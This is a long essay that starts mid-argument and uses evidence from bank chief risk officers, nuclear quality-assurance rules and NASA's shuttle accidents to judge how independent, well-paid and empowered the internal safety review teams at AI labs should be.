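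These differences are enormous, but only seven CROs reported to the board and six to the chief executive, so one or two banks that did unusually well or badly in the crisis could change the result a great deal. Aebi and colleagues measured reporting lines before the crisis, so the losses can't have caused them, but they acknowledge that they had no good way to rule out some other difference between the banks as the explanation. The result is a reason to take reporting lines seriously, but it doesn't establish that changing whom the CRO reports to would make a 52-point difference.

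Their findings about formal posts are based on more banks. In the full sample, about one bank in eight had a CRO on its executive board, and shareholders in these banks did no better or worse than those in other banks. Having a dedicated risk committee made no significant difference either.

In the smaller sample, Aebi and colleagues also accounted for how often the committee met. Before counting meetings, a bank with a risk committee did about 31 points worse than a bank without one, but each meeting during the year was associated with an improvement of about 5 points. By this estimate, a committee had to meet at least seven times a year for its bank to do better than one with no committee. The average was about four. The sample is too small for the exact break-even point to mean much, but the pattern is what one would expect if some boards had set up committees and then hardly used them.

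The Risk Management Index counts a director's financial experience as a strength, but Aebi and colleagues found that, among the 372 banks, those with a larger share of directors from banking and insurance had worse returns in the crisis. Perhaps experience helps on a committee that oversees risk, but makes directors elsewhere on the board more comfortable with taking it. The two studies measured experience differently, so it is hard to tell whether this explains the results.

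### Riskier products after the appointment

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) examined the derivatives that the 157 largest US banks bought and sold between 1995 and 2010. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a company repays its debts. Banks with a chief risk officer (CRO) used substantially more swaps, credit derivatives and options negotiated privately between two parties, according to the University of Toronto, where Pernell works. These contracts can be hard to get out of, and they are worth little if the other party can't pay. The same banks used no more futures and forwards, which are older and generally safer.

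Pernell and colleagues suggest two mechanisms, one of which concerns the risk experts' own aims. Risk experts had gained influence in banks during the troubled 1980s and lost it in the boom of the 1990s, when few executives worried about disaster. To show they were still useful, they began to present themselves as able to raise risk-adjusted return, the profit a bank makes relative to the risk it takes.

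Pernell told the American Sociological Association that chief risk officers saw derivatives as tools to "bring risk up to the edge of allowable limits". Suppose a trading desk is allowed to risk losing up to $100 million in a month, and its present positions could lose $60 million. A risk officer who wants to prevent disaster would welcome the spare $40 million, but one who wants the highest return for the permitted risk would see it as waste and could use it up quickly with derivatives.

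The other mechanism is what psychologists call "moral licensing", in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to do something irresponsible afterwards. Pernell and colleagues argue that the same can happen to an organisation. In their account, when a bank appointed a CRO, the managers of its trading desks assumed that somebody else was dealing with risk and policed their own traders less.

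These two problems need different remedies. A company can deal with the first by choosing an officer who wants to avoid catastrophe and paying her in a way that rewards avoiding it. Even a very cautious officer won't solve the second, because her reputation for caution is what lets the captains become less careful. To solve that one, the company has to keep the captains responsible for their own doors.

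The evidence for the mechanisms is weaker than the evidence that derivatives increased. Pernell acknowledges that Canada is a problem for both, because many Canadian banks appointed CROs before the crisis but had far less trouble with derivatives. She asks whether Canadian CROs had different aims or whether chief executives and investors there controlled them better.

The order of events also doesn't establish causation. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives trading operations in one year had stronger risk functions in the next. A bank that plans to expand in credit derivatives has a good reason to hire someone who understands them, and it may do so shortly before the expansion. The appointment would then precede the expansion without causing it. Derivatives can also protect a bank against losses, so a larger holding doesn't always mean more danger, although the concentration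 in the riskiest kinds makes protection a less likely explanation.

### Banks that had no choice

Banks chose whether to appoint a CRO and how much power to give the post, which complicates all three studies. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 removed part of that choice by requiring a risk committee at banks with at least $10 billion in assets and a CRO at those with at least $50 billion. Banks had until 2015 to comply. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues treated this as a natural experiment in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019), using data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. Their main measure of risk was volatility, or how much a bank's share price moved from day to day.

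One of their two methods, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in another. Suppose a new law makes every ferry company employ a safety officer, and at companies that had none, accidents fall from ten a year to six. Better weather could also explain the drop, so a researcher checks companies that already had a safety officer, which the law didn't affect. If their accidents fell from nine to five, both groups improved by four and the law apparently had no effect. The method assumes that without the law both groups would have changed by the same amount.

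Fourteen banks in the study had to add a risk committee. Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared them with 38 banks that were also above the threshold but already had one, leaving out the years between the law's passage and each bank's compliance. Volatility fell in both groups after 2010, and the difference between the two declines was too small to distinguish from chance.

Regression discontinuity compares banks just above and just below the threshold. A bank with $9.9 billion in assets is much like one with $10.1 billion, but only the larger bank is required to have a committee. If committees reduce risk, volatility should drop at the $10 billion line. Few banks were that close to it, so Balasubramanyan and colleagues included those with between $3 billion and $17 billion and adjusted for size. They found no significant drop.

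Their evidence on CROs is much weaker. Only four banks had to appoint one, and the comparison group had 19. Volatility at the four was 23 percent higher than the comparison group's experience would have predicted, but this effect disappeared when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009. Volatility had risen more during the crisis at the banks that already had a CRO, so it probably had further to fall afterwards, and that alone could make the other four look worse. The threshold method did not help because only three usable banks were near $50 billion.

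With only four banks, this study could easily have missed a real benefit of moderate size, so it doesn't prove that CROs are useless. The result for committees is more informative, though fourteen banks is also a small sample.

A longer version of the study, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, uses data up to 2018. The researchers ran 120 analyses with different methods and measures of risk, and summarise the results in *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023). The required committee or CRO was associated with significantly lower risk in 3 percent of the analyses, significantly higher risk in 14 percent, and no significant difference in 83 percent. A few analyses would have shown a reduction by chance even if the law had done nothing, so the 3 percent is not evidence that it worked. However, the analyses reuse the same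 banks, so together they provide much less evidence than 120 independent tests would.

The average bank used the word "risk" 170 times in its filings in 2005 and 322 times in 2015. But the increase was no greater at the banks that had to change than at those that already complied.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Banks and period | Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul and Yerramilli | 72 banks, 1995–2010 | Stronger and weaker risk functions | Average loss on the worst 5 percent of days | 5.4 to 13.2 percent lower for one standard deviation on the index |
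| Aebi and colleagues | 85 banks with reporting lines, 2007–08 | CRO reporting to the board or to the chief executive, each against other banks | Return to shareholders | About 24 points better (board), 28 points worse (chief executive) |
| Pernell and colleagues | 157 banks, 1995–2010 | Banks with and without a CRO | Use of derivatives | More of the riskiest kinds |
| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | 94 banks, 2005–2015 | Banks that had to change and banks that already complied | Daily movement of the share price | No detectable effect of a committee, too few banks to judge CROs |

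Much of the disagreement goes away once one separates whether a bank has a CRO from how much power the CRO has. Ellul and Yerramilli found that every bank in their sample had a CRO by 2008, up from 40 percent in 1994, so their crisis results largely compare strong risk functions with weak ones. Their broad definition included chief credit officers and compliance officers with company-wide duties, whereas Balasubramanyan and colleagues required the word "risk" in the title. None of the four studies found that having a CRO by itself makes a bank safer, which is probably the firmest conclusion the banking evidence supports.

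*Risk governance*, a study of US bank holding companies after regulators had intervened, supports the same conclusion. It examined what boards did about risk appetite, the amount of risk a company is willing to take. These practices were strongly associated with both performance and tail risk, and banks that adopted them performed better. This too is an association, and well-run banks may be quicker to adopt good practices.

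Whether a bank wanted a CRO also matters. A bank with more than $50 billion in assets that still had no CRO in 2010, after the financial crisis, was unusual. *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023), from Drexel University's LeBow College of Business, suggests that the banks that benefit from a CRO or a risk committee may already have had them before the law. If so, the natural experiment measured the effect on the banks with the least to gain. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also mention that some banks may have made purely ceremonial appointments.

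Most of the AI companies that agreed to form internal safety teams by the end of December 2026 already had safety staff, and the commitment was voluntary. But a company that creates a team mainly to meet the deadline resembles the banks that had to comply, and their record gives little reason to expect much from such a team. Acting voluntarily isn't always enough either. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite earlier research concluding that the risk committees financial institutions set up voluntarily between 1994 and 2008 had a largely symbolic effect.

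Cautious banks may be more likely both to lend carefully and to appoint a powerful CRO, so the CRO may get credit for risk that would have been low anyway. Ellul and Yerramilli tested this with the Russian financial crisis of 1998. Banks with above-average tail risk in 1998 had weaker risk functions over the next decade and improved them no faster than other banks. If banks adjusted their risk management to their needs, those that suffered most in 1998 should have strengthened it most afterwards. The result looks more like a lasting difference in culture, which is evidence against giving the CRO all the credit.

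The link between the index and tail risk held when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of constant differences in culture. But a bank can also become more cautious, say after a new chief executive arrives, and then cut its risks and promote its CRO at once. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore used only the part of each bank's score that they could predict from what other banks of similar size had done between 1998 and 2000, on the reasoning that a bank's rivals don't change their risk departments because it has become more cautious. The link held again, although the test isn't conclusive, because banks of similar size may share regulators and lines of business. Ellul and Yerramilli think that strong risk functions restrain banks and that changes in caution also play a part, and that the two are very hard to tell apart.

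A good risk function need not lower the total amount of risk. A ferry company that hires an excellent safety officer might decide it can now sail in winter. Balasubramanyan and colleagues point out that some banks may have found they were taking too much risk and others too little, in which case average risk would hardly change. This could be a success for a bank, but for an AI lab it depends on who bears the extra risk, because a safety team that makes managers confident enough to release more dangerous models may leave the public no safer.

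### Overruled warnings that nobody investigates

Most of what NASA and the nuclear industry can teach about safety functions comes from inquiries into disasters, but these give a seriously biased sample of overruled warnings. After a disaster, investigators read the memos and find that somebody had given a warning. When a manager overrules a warning and all goes well, nobody investigates, so no report describes it. Someone who reads only inquiry reports could easily conclude that managers who overrule safety staff are usually wrong.

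Suppose the ferry company's safety officer objects to 100 sailings over several years, the operations director overrules her every time, and two of the boats sink. Investigators will find an ignored warning in both cases, but they will say little about the 98 sailings that arrived safely. To judge whether she can identify dangerous sailings, we also need to know how often boats sink when she doesn't object. If 18 of the company's other 900 sailings sank, the rate is 2 percent with or without an objection, and she can't tell a dangerous sailing from a safe one. If only one of the 900 sank, the sailings she objected to were 18 times as dangerous as the rest.

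Judging safety functions by publicized failures can make them look worse than they are. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) says they probably don't, because JPMorgan Chase had both when a flawed trading strategy cost it $6 billion that year. But JPMorgan came to mind because it had lost the money, and banks whose risk officers had talked them out of a similar strategy were not in the news.

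This objection has limits. The 98 safe arrivals don't show that the operations director was right, because a one-in-fifty chance of sinking is far too high for a ferry. An inquiry also doesn't need statistics to establish how people made a decision. Leaving NASA's safety staff out of the Challenger teleconference would have been a defect even if the shuttle had returned safely. But one inquiry can't establish how often organisations with the same defect avoid an accident, or how often organisations without it have one anyway.

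The banking studies answer part of the objection because their samples include banks that did well alongside those that did badly. Ellul and Yerramilli chose banks by size, and Aebi and colleagues chose them by whether records were available, rather than picking banks that had failed. Balasubramanyan and colleagues' sample is weaker in this respect because it leaves out banks that failed or were acquired, and a good risk officer might have made the most difference at some of those.

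The choice of years is a subtler source of selection, because the most favourable results come from 2007 and 2008, when almost any kind of caution helped. Aebi and colleagues found that, among their 372 banks, those with the best returns in 2005 and 2006 tended to do worse in the crisis. They accept that a more powerful CRO may reduce a bank's profits somewhat in ordinary times. Ellul and Yerramilli found that a high index score went with better share returns only in the crisis years. Their longer study eases this concern because it covers many calm years and still finds lower tail risk, along with higher profits.

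None of the four studies counts warnings, so they don't show how often a CRO objected, how often the bank went ahead anyway, or who turned out to be right. A CRO who stopped ten ruinous trades and one who stopped ten good ones would get the same score on the Risk Management Index if they had the same rank, relative pay and kind of committee above them.

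## Choosing whom the function reports to, who staffs it and how they are paid

A bank scores higher on the Risk Management Index if its CRO has high rank and relatively high pay. Those features are easy to count, but they matter only if they help the CRO object when objecting is expensive. The American nuclear industry has worked under a rule about that situation since 1970.

### The nuclear rule

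Criterion I of Appendix B, the federal quality assurance rule for nuclear plants, requires that the people who check work have enough authority and "organizational freedom" to identify problems, propose or provide solutions, and verify that the solutions are carried out. They must report to a level of management that can give them this freedom, including "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations".

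The words "when opposed" narrow the requirement. Safety staff may discuss budgets and plan their inspections around the timetable, but they need protection when money or time conflicts with safety. On the ferries, the operations director could reasonably ask the safety officer to inspect boats at night, when they are idle. But if he also set her bonus, he couldn't expect a frank report about the bow door on the first morning of the holiday season.

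Criterion I requires this result but lets the company decide how to organise itself. A utility may create a separate quality department, keep its checkers inside the plant's own organisation, or hire contractors, but it remains responsible for the checking. It must set out in writing the duties and authority of everyone whose work affects safety, and give those who run any part of the quality programme direct access to the managers they need to do the job. Other criteria in Appendix B bar inspectors from inspecting their own work and auditors from auditing areas they are directly responsible for. eCFR's *§ 72.142 Quality assurance organization*, the rule for storing spent nuclear fuel, has almost the same wording on independence.

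The drawback is that a company can defend almost any reporting structure as giving "sufficient" independence. The dispute in the 1970s over checkers who reported to construction superintendents was about whether they were independent enough. Nuclear operators at least have to persuade a regulator, which reviews the quality programme before granting a licence. An AI lab has no such reviewer, so its board would have to decide what counts as sufficient, preferably before a dispute arises.

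Criterion I does not explicitly grant the power to stop work, but operators can add it. The quality programme for Fermi 3, a reactor planned in Michigan, gives quality staff and inspectors the authority and the duty to stop work that departs from approved procedures or may endanger safety. That authority and duty also cover work at suppliers' premises.

### The proposed alternative to Appendix B

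In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to revise its regulations wholesale. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule from July 2026, would leave Criterion I in place but add Appendix T, an optional replacement for all of Appendix B. The public could comment until 31 August, and the NRC plans to publish the final rule on 26 February 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

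A company could use Appendix T only for a plant that repeats a design somebody has already built and operated, with no change to the design or manufacture of the equipment that matters for safety. The NRC cites complaints that Appendix B is inflexible, that its language reflects the technology of the 1970s, and that many suppliers outside the nuclear industry don't know it. Appendix T draws on an international quality standard and has companies match the amount of checking to the importance of the equipment.

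The new version would require companies to give independent assessment teams "sufficient authority and freedom from line management", but it doesn't mention cost or schedule. This is stricter in one respect, because the freedom applies all the time and not just during a conflict. But it covers only the assessment teams, whereas Criterion I covers everyone who performs quality assurance. A team outside line management can also still share a bonus for finishing the plant on time. Appendix T also lacks Criterion I's guarantee of direct access to managers.

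In *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's panel of outside experts, concluded that Appendix T was an adequate substitute for Appendix B at repeat plants. NRC staff had told the committee that the new text supports every attribute of quality in Appendix B. The committee also suggested that the NRC reconsider the restriction to repeat plants and let first-of-a-kind plants use Appendix T.

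That suggestion fits poorly with the NRC's argument for lighter oversight, which is that inspectors have already verified the design and manufacturing methods at the first plant. Each new frontier model, by contrast, is in effect the first of its kind, and the lab finds out what the model can do by testing it. Criterion I is therefore the better nuclear rule for a lab to copy.

The same proposal would no longer require operators to have a plant's whole emergency preparedness programme reviewed by people with no direct responsibility for it. The NRC notes that operators could still use independent reviewers. Careful operators probably will, but the requirement matters most for less careful ones.

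### What British inspectors look for

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is more specific about staffing. Its *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023) is guidance for ONR inspectors and does not bind operators. It describes an "independent challenge" function whose staff question decisions that could affect nuclear safety and require managers to explain or justify them.

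ONR describes an independent challenger as someone with no line management responsibility for the activity, no "vested interest" in it, and no part in developing the idea or decision under review. Reporting directly to the board does not ensure the last condition, since an engineer who does so may still have designed the safeguard under review.

ONR separates challenge from advice. An adviser helps managers make a good decision and may share responsibility for the result, while a challenger asks whether the decision is good enough. On the ferries, one person might help the captains write the storm procedure while another looks for a storm that would make it fail. A company needs both, because good advice leaves fewer bad decisions for the challenger to catch, but ONR suggests that the company may have to put them in separate teams.

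ONR also expects the challenge function to report directly to the most senior safety director and to have access to the board through that person. This is consistent with the thin evidence from banks whose CROs reported to the board. Ideally, the board would include a dedicated safety director. ONR expects the function's staff to have "status and gravitas" as well as technical competence, and it lists influencing skills among the competencies that operators should assess and train.

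The function has something close to a veto at a few points named in advance and gives advice everywhere else. Its staff can examine any area that bears on safety, escalate a concern to the top of the organisation and, if necessary, advise managers to halt an activity. Managers who reject a formal letter of concern should reply formally and record why. For some steps, such as returning a plant to service, ONR wants operators to get the function's agreement at a hold point, a stage that work may not pass without a release. This arrangement seems a sensible compromise for a lab that worries about letting safety staff block everything.

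Two conditions in British nuclear licences support internal oversight. One requires every site to have a nuclear safety committee, with at least one member who is independent of the operator's business present at each meeting. The other requires the operator to control any change to its organisation or staffing that could affect safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) applies this second condition to the operator's internal safety advisers and challengers, so an operator must work out the consequences before it dissolves its oversight team in a reorganisation.

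A forum of British nuclear safety directors publishes a good practice guide on independent oversight, and ONR refers inspectors to it. The people who run these functions therefore helped to define the standard for them, which gives it some practical credibility. But neither regulators nor operators have shown that plants organised this way have fewer accidents.

### NASA before Challenger

NASA's reporting lines in 1986 would have failed both the American and the British tests for nuclear power. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, the director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of the shuttle hardware. The quality director's staff checked that delivered hardware met its specification and acted as a "watch dog" over the engineers' judgment about problems. They could do the first job under the head of engineering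 because he also wanted parts that fit, but the second meant telling him that his own people were wrong.

The Kennedy Space Center in Florida, which prepared the shuttle for launch, had many safety and quality offices. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that most of these offices, whose inspectors checked technicians' work, reported to supervisors responsible for getting the shuttle ready.

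NASA also had too few safety staff. Two people at headquarters spent part of their week on the shuttle's reliability and quality, which together amounted to about a third of one full-time job. Marshall was losing safety staff while more frequent flights created more anomalies to investigate and left less time to do so before the next launch. When Challenger took off, NASA had not yet entered a booster seal problem from the previous mission into its system for assessing problems.

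If Marshall's quality director had reported to the head of NASA, he would still have had fewer people each year to track more flights. The commission recommended a strong central safety authority combined with a panel of working-level staff who dealt with flight operations.

### Columbia and technical authority

NASA responded by creating a headquarters safety office under an associate administrator who reported to the head of the agency, but this solved the problem only on paper. In 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the office set policy and gave advice but did not run the safety work. The safety staff who supported the shuttle still depended largely on the shuttle programme for their funding.

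The money mattered because a programme manager who pays for safety analysis can decide how much of it to buy. If the manager declines to fund a study, the safety staff have no analysis of their own to set against the programme's. At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, which managed the shuttle programme, one safety official represented the centre, the programme and headquarters at once. The board saw this as a conflict of interest and a single point of failure.

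Unlike their predecessors before Challenger, safety staff attended the meetings about the foam that had struck Columbia's wing. The accident investigation board concluded that they went along with the analysis instead of questioning it, even as managers turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the damage. Attending did not help because the safety staff had neither independent analysis nor an independent budget.

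The board went further than moving the safety office and recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. The authority would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify for itself that the shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost.

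The aim is to make different people responsible for the deadline and the safety standard. When one manager is responsible for both, relaxing the standard is often the easiest way to meet the deadline. Suppose the ferry company requires two working radars on every boat, and one breaks an hour before departure. If only the safety officer can waive the requirement, the operations director has to convince someone who gains nothing from leaving on time, rather than making the decision himself.

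NASA first gave this authority to its chief engineer, who appointed specialists to act for him on particular subjects. It later divided the authority into three branches, covering engineering, safety, and health and medicine. People who hold technical authority work alongside a project, but their funding and chain of command are outside it. If they and the project manager disagree, either can appeal, ultimately to the head of NASA. The authority is less than a full veto, because NASA's rules allow the manager to proceed at risk while an appeal is pending if that is in the project's interest.

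The shuttle flew 22 more missions after Columbia without losing another crew, but this is weak evidence that the reform worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate it had about a two-in-three chance of completing 22 safe missions without changing anything. NASA also changed the foam, the inspections in orbit and much else. The stronger evidence for technical authority is the failure of the earlier arrangement, in which NASA gave its safety chief a senior title but left the budget with the programme.

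### HBOS

Of the banking cases, HBOS had the formal structure that looked best, and its choice of people did the most to undermine that structure. The bank was formed in 2001 when Halifax, a mortgage lender, merged with Bank of Scotland, and its assets roughly doubled over the next six years. Its corporate division lent heavily on commercial property and also bought stakes in some of the companies it lent to. HBOS relied on loans from other institutions, and when they stopped lending in the autumn of 2008, it could not survive without government support. Lloyds TSB took it over in January 2009. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which investigated the failure in 2013, put the corporate division's losses on bad loans between 2008 and 2011 at £25 billion, about a fifth of what it had lent.

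Britain's two financial regulators published their own report, *The failure of HBOS plc*, in 2015. HBOS had organised itself according to the three lines of defence, and its organisation chart showed the required functions. An outside review endorsed its risk framework in 2004.

The second line at HBOS consisted of a central department, Group Risk, and risk staff inside each division. The divisions had a great deal of autonomy, so the divisional risk staff were the ones close enough to the loans to see their problems. These staff were paid partly on the results of the division they were checking.

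Suppose a risk officer in the corporate division, whose bonus depends on the division's results, has doubts about a £200 million loan to a property developer. The fee for arranging the loan counts towards this year's results, but a default would probably come several years later. If she objects, she lowers her own bonus now to prevent a loss that may never happen and that her successor would have to explain. Most large loans involve some doubt, and even an honest officer may resolve it in the division's favour a little more often than she otherwise would.

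Group Risk could have corrected for this if its leaders had known what to look for. But HBOS had three group risk directors in three years, and none of them had a background in risk. The parliamentary commission added that they knew their hopes of promotion lay elsewhere in the bank. Someone who expects to run a division in two years has a reason not to antagonize the current division heads. A director who stays for a year also leaves long before most of the bad loans she reviewed have failed, so she never learns which of her judgments were wrong.

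Group Risk also had no veto, so it could influence the divisions but not stop them. HBOS's regulator at the time, the Financial Services Authority, told the bank in 2004 that its group risk staff needed more influence over the business. In 2012 the regulator found that people in the corporate division had regarded risk management as a constraint on their business rather than part of it. By then HBOS had also dismissed Paul Moore, the risk manager who said he had warned about its growth.

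It is hard to say which of these weaknesses did the most damage, and the board wanted growth so much that it might have overridden even a much better risk function. The lack of a veto is the most obvious defect but may not be the most important. A director with no experience of risk would not have known which loans to veto, whereas an experienced one, even without a veto, could have gone to the board with a list of the worst loans and an estimate of how a fall in property prices would affect them. I would fix competence and tenure first, then pay, and only then consider a veto.

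International regulators addressed the pay problem in 2009, when the Financial Stability Forum's *Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* called on banks to pay risk staff independently of the business areas they oversee, and enough to reflect the importance of their work. This resolves the loan officer's dilemma over bonuses but not over career prospects, because a bank that follows the principle exactly can still use the risk department as an eighteen-month posting for future division heads.

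### The case for keeping safety staff close

Moving safety staff away from the work has drawbacks, as Bill Morrison feared when he amended Appendix B. In 1986, NASA's Johnson Space Center had many safety and quality engineers, none of whom worked for the people at Marshall responsible for the boosters. But the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that these engineers lacked expertise in Marshall's hardware, which limited how well they could oversee it.

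Anette Mikes surveyed risk officers and found that those who relied on the rulebook lost credibility. She later followed risk staff at two large British banks, with Matthew Hall and Yuval Millo, to study how such people gain influence. *How Experts Gain Influence* (2013) reports that the influential experts looked for new problems their knowledge could help solve and built tools that other managers used in their own decisions. They also worked with those managers in person and explained technical results in terms a decision-maker could act on. Risk staff can do all of this without formal powers, though nearly all of it requires regular contact with managers.

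The research covers only two banks, and a risk officer's influence does not necessarily make a bank safer. An officer can become very popular with a trading desk by helping it use up its spare $40 million. Still, the research explains why a safety function with a perfect reporting line might achieve nothing. If researchers at a lab meet the safety staff only when a release needs a signature, they will probably disclose only what the form requires.

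In *Managing Risks* (2012), Robert Kaplan and Anette Mikes suggest that how closely risk managers should work with the people they oversee depends on how quickly the risks change. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds spacecraft for NASA, used boards of independent experts to challenge its project engineers. A space mission's dangers change little during the years of development, so a board could meet once or twice a year. At JPMorgan's private bank, a trade could change the risks within hours, so risk managers worked alongside the business and reported both to its managers and to a central risk department.

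Kaplan and Mikes warn that such embedded staff can "go native" and start helping with deals they should be questioning. The ONR has the same worry about safety advisers who work inside the teams they advise. It wants these advisers to have a formal reporting line to the director accountable for nuclear safety and regular contact with colleagues doing the same job elsewhere.

A company can therefore decide where a safety officer works separately from whom she reports to. She can work alongside the captains and hear about a sticking bow door weeks before it appears in a logbook, while somebody outside operations appoints her, pays her and decides on her promotion. NASA's technical authority works roughly this way. She will still find it uncomfortable to object to close colleagues, but rotating staff between teams can limit the discomfort. AI systems change during training, so a lab has more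 in common with the private bank than with a spacecraft project, and it probably needs embedded staff.

### Applying the test to AI labs

In July 2026, OpenAI put safety and research under one vice president. This resembles the arrangement at Marshall, since in both organisations the person in charge of building the product also became the boss of people who were supposed to question it. The comparison doesn't apply to alignment researchers, who belong in the first line and may well work better inside the research organisation. But someone who judges whether a model's refusals are reliable enough for release is doing oversight, and by ONR's standard should report outside that organisation.

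OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has access to the company's leadership, but the chief executive or a delegate appoints its members for one-year terms. A member who objects to a release therefore depends on one of them for reappointment within a year. Longer terms would reduce this dependence, as would a rule that only the board's Safety and Security Committee can remove a member early. OpenAI could make either change without giving the group a veto.

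Anthropic avoided HBOS's mistake when it appointed Jared Kaplan as Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, since he was well qualified for the job. But he fails the British test of independence, both because he is a leader of the research under review and because he is a co-founder with a large financial interest in the company. An expert deputy with no part in building the models could provide that independence, as long as the deputy had direct access to the board.

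The number of hours that qualified people who had no part in building the model spend on each release is a better measure of how much checking a lab can do than job titles are. It also matters whether that number is rising or falling. If a lab doubles its releases but keeps the same six reviewers, each release gets half as much attention. Marshall's safety function weakened in this way, without anyone having to decide that safety mattered less.

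Labs could also adopt the British rule on reorganisations. Before dissolving or merging a safety team, a lab would list the team's duties, name who will take over each one, and have someone outside the reorganisation check that those people have the time and skill. In August, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about whether its Preparedness team still existed. Such a document would have shown who was doing the team's work, which matters more.

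Labs differ most from the older industries in pay. Their staff commonly receive part of it in equity, which at a fast-growing lab can be worth far more than their salary. That looks like a vested interest under the ONR's wording. Staff at a nuclear utility may own shares too, but the share price of a company with many power stations barely moves when one of them restarts a week late. A lab's value depends heavily on its next few models, which its safety staff may need to delay.

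The usual argument for equity is that it gives employees a reason to avoid a disaster that would ruin the company, but a reviewer who holds shares can still expect to profit from a release that risks one. Suppose her shares are worth $1 million and releasing a model on time would raise their value by $100,000, but there is a 1 percent chance that the model causes a catastrophe and makes them worthless. Her expected gain from the release is 99 percent of $100,000, or $99,000, and her expected loss is 1 percent of $1 million, or $10,000, so on average she gains $89,000 if the company releases the model.

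Suppose the catastrophe would do $50 billion of damage to other people. The expected cost to them is $500 million, but her own calculation doesn't change, because her shares can't be worth less than nothing. Equity gives her a reason to care whether the company survives, but not how much harm a disaster does beyond that. Many safety researchers care a great deal anyway, and some took the job for that reason. A lab should still avoid a pay scheme that works only if its reviewers disregard their own financial incentives.

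A lab could reduce the conflict by paying its reviewers in cash, or by fixing the dollar value of their awards so that a delayed release costs them nothing. It could also exchange the shares they already own for a diversified fund. Anthropic applied the same principle when it chose trustees with no financial stake in the company for its Long-Term Benefit Trust. If a reviewer's holding is too large or too hard to sell, the lab could at least disclose it to the board and keep her out of decisions that would sharply change its value.

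Paying reviewers only in cash is expensive and could leave the lab with a safety function that is independent but weak. If researchers receive equity and reviewers receive only a salary, the best people will be tempted to stay in research. The salary would have to be high enough to make up for the shares reviewers give up. The board, or one of its committees, should set the amount, because a reviewer whose high salary depends each year on the head of research is no more independent than one with shares.

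## Setting limits that management cannot quietly move

A limit set in advance gives an independent reviewer something firmer to point to than her own judgment. Lehman Brothers had such limits and checked its position against them daily, but it still took on the risks that helped to bankrupt it.

### Lehman loosens its limits

Lehman's main measure of risk was "risk appetite", the amount it could lose in a year and still make an acceptable profit. Each day staff added up the possible losses from falling markets, defaulting borrowers and unusual events, and compared the total, called usage, with a limit. Managers could exceed the limits for single businesses fairly easily, but Lehman told its regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that the limit for the whole firm was a "binding constraint" that "could not be exceeded under any circumstances", according to *Public Policy Issues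 Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner* (Valukas, 2010).

Lehman's own staff gave a different account to Anton Valukas, the lawyer who investigated the collapse for the bankruptcy court. Most of them said that when a limit was exceeded, senior managers could grant a temporary exemption or raise the limit (Valukas, 2010, *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*).

Until 2006 the bank had mostly acquired loans and property to resell. That year it changed its strategy and began to keep more of them. These assets promised high profits but would be hard to sell in a bad market. A planning presentation that March projected that risk appetite would grow by 15 percent a year.

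At the end of 2006, Lehman's management raised the firm-wide limit for the next year by 43 percent, from $2.3 billion to $3.3 billion. Madelyn Antoncic, the chief risk officer, had argued for $2.6 or $2.7 billion, an increase of 13 to 17 percent, which would have allowed roughly the growth in the March plan. To justify the higher number, Lehman also changed how it calculated the limit. Valukas found that the old method would have made it several hundred million dollars lower.

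In January 2007, Lehman's directors heard about the large increase and agreed that the firm needed to take more risk to compete.

Another limit capped the size of any single takeover loan, by the amount lent and by how much Lehman might lose on it. Lehman had agreed to this cap with the credit rating agencies and told outsiders it would make exceptions only in "rare circumstances". The cap depended partly on capital, and Lehman had less than its competitors, so its cap was lower and it had to turn down or share some big deals. In late 2006 the executives decided to stop enforcing the cap. Antoncic and Alex Kirk, who was in charge of these loans, wanted to keep it, but Richard Fuld, the chief executive, and two senior colleagues overruled them.

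By July 2007 Lehman had committed to about 30 deals above the old loss threshold of $250 million, some of them six times above it. On 24 of its largest deals it had promised roughly $10 billion more than the cap would have allowed. Antoncic recalled a colleague telling her that he liked all the deals under consideration. She answered that he could like one or another, but not all of them at once. A bank needs limits on its total risk as well as a committee that approves loans one by one, because the same downturn can ruin all of its loans even if each looked sensible on its own.

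### Archstone

In May 2007 Lehman agreed to help buy Archstone, a company that owned more than 88,000 American apartments, in a deal worth about $22 billion. Lehman's share included $8.5 billion of debt and $2.3 billion of "bridge equity", an ownership stake it planned to sell to other investors within about six months of closing. If nobody bought the stake, Lehman would still own it while property prices fell.

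Lehman's risk managers told Valukas they had very little input into this decision. The bank apparently made no systematic estimate beforehand of how the Archstone deal would affect its risk usage, although it was obvious from the start that the deal would take the bank over its limit.

From May to August, Lehman left its $2.3 billion stake in Archstone out of its usage figure. In June the finance chief, Christopher O'Meara, told the board that usage had averaged $2.6 billion over the quarter, against a limit of $3.3 billion. By then daily usage had climbed almost to the limit, even without Archstone, but the average didn't show this. Management waited until 15 October to tell the directors that the bank had been over its limit for more than four months.

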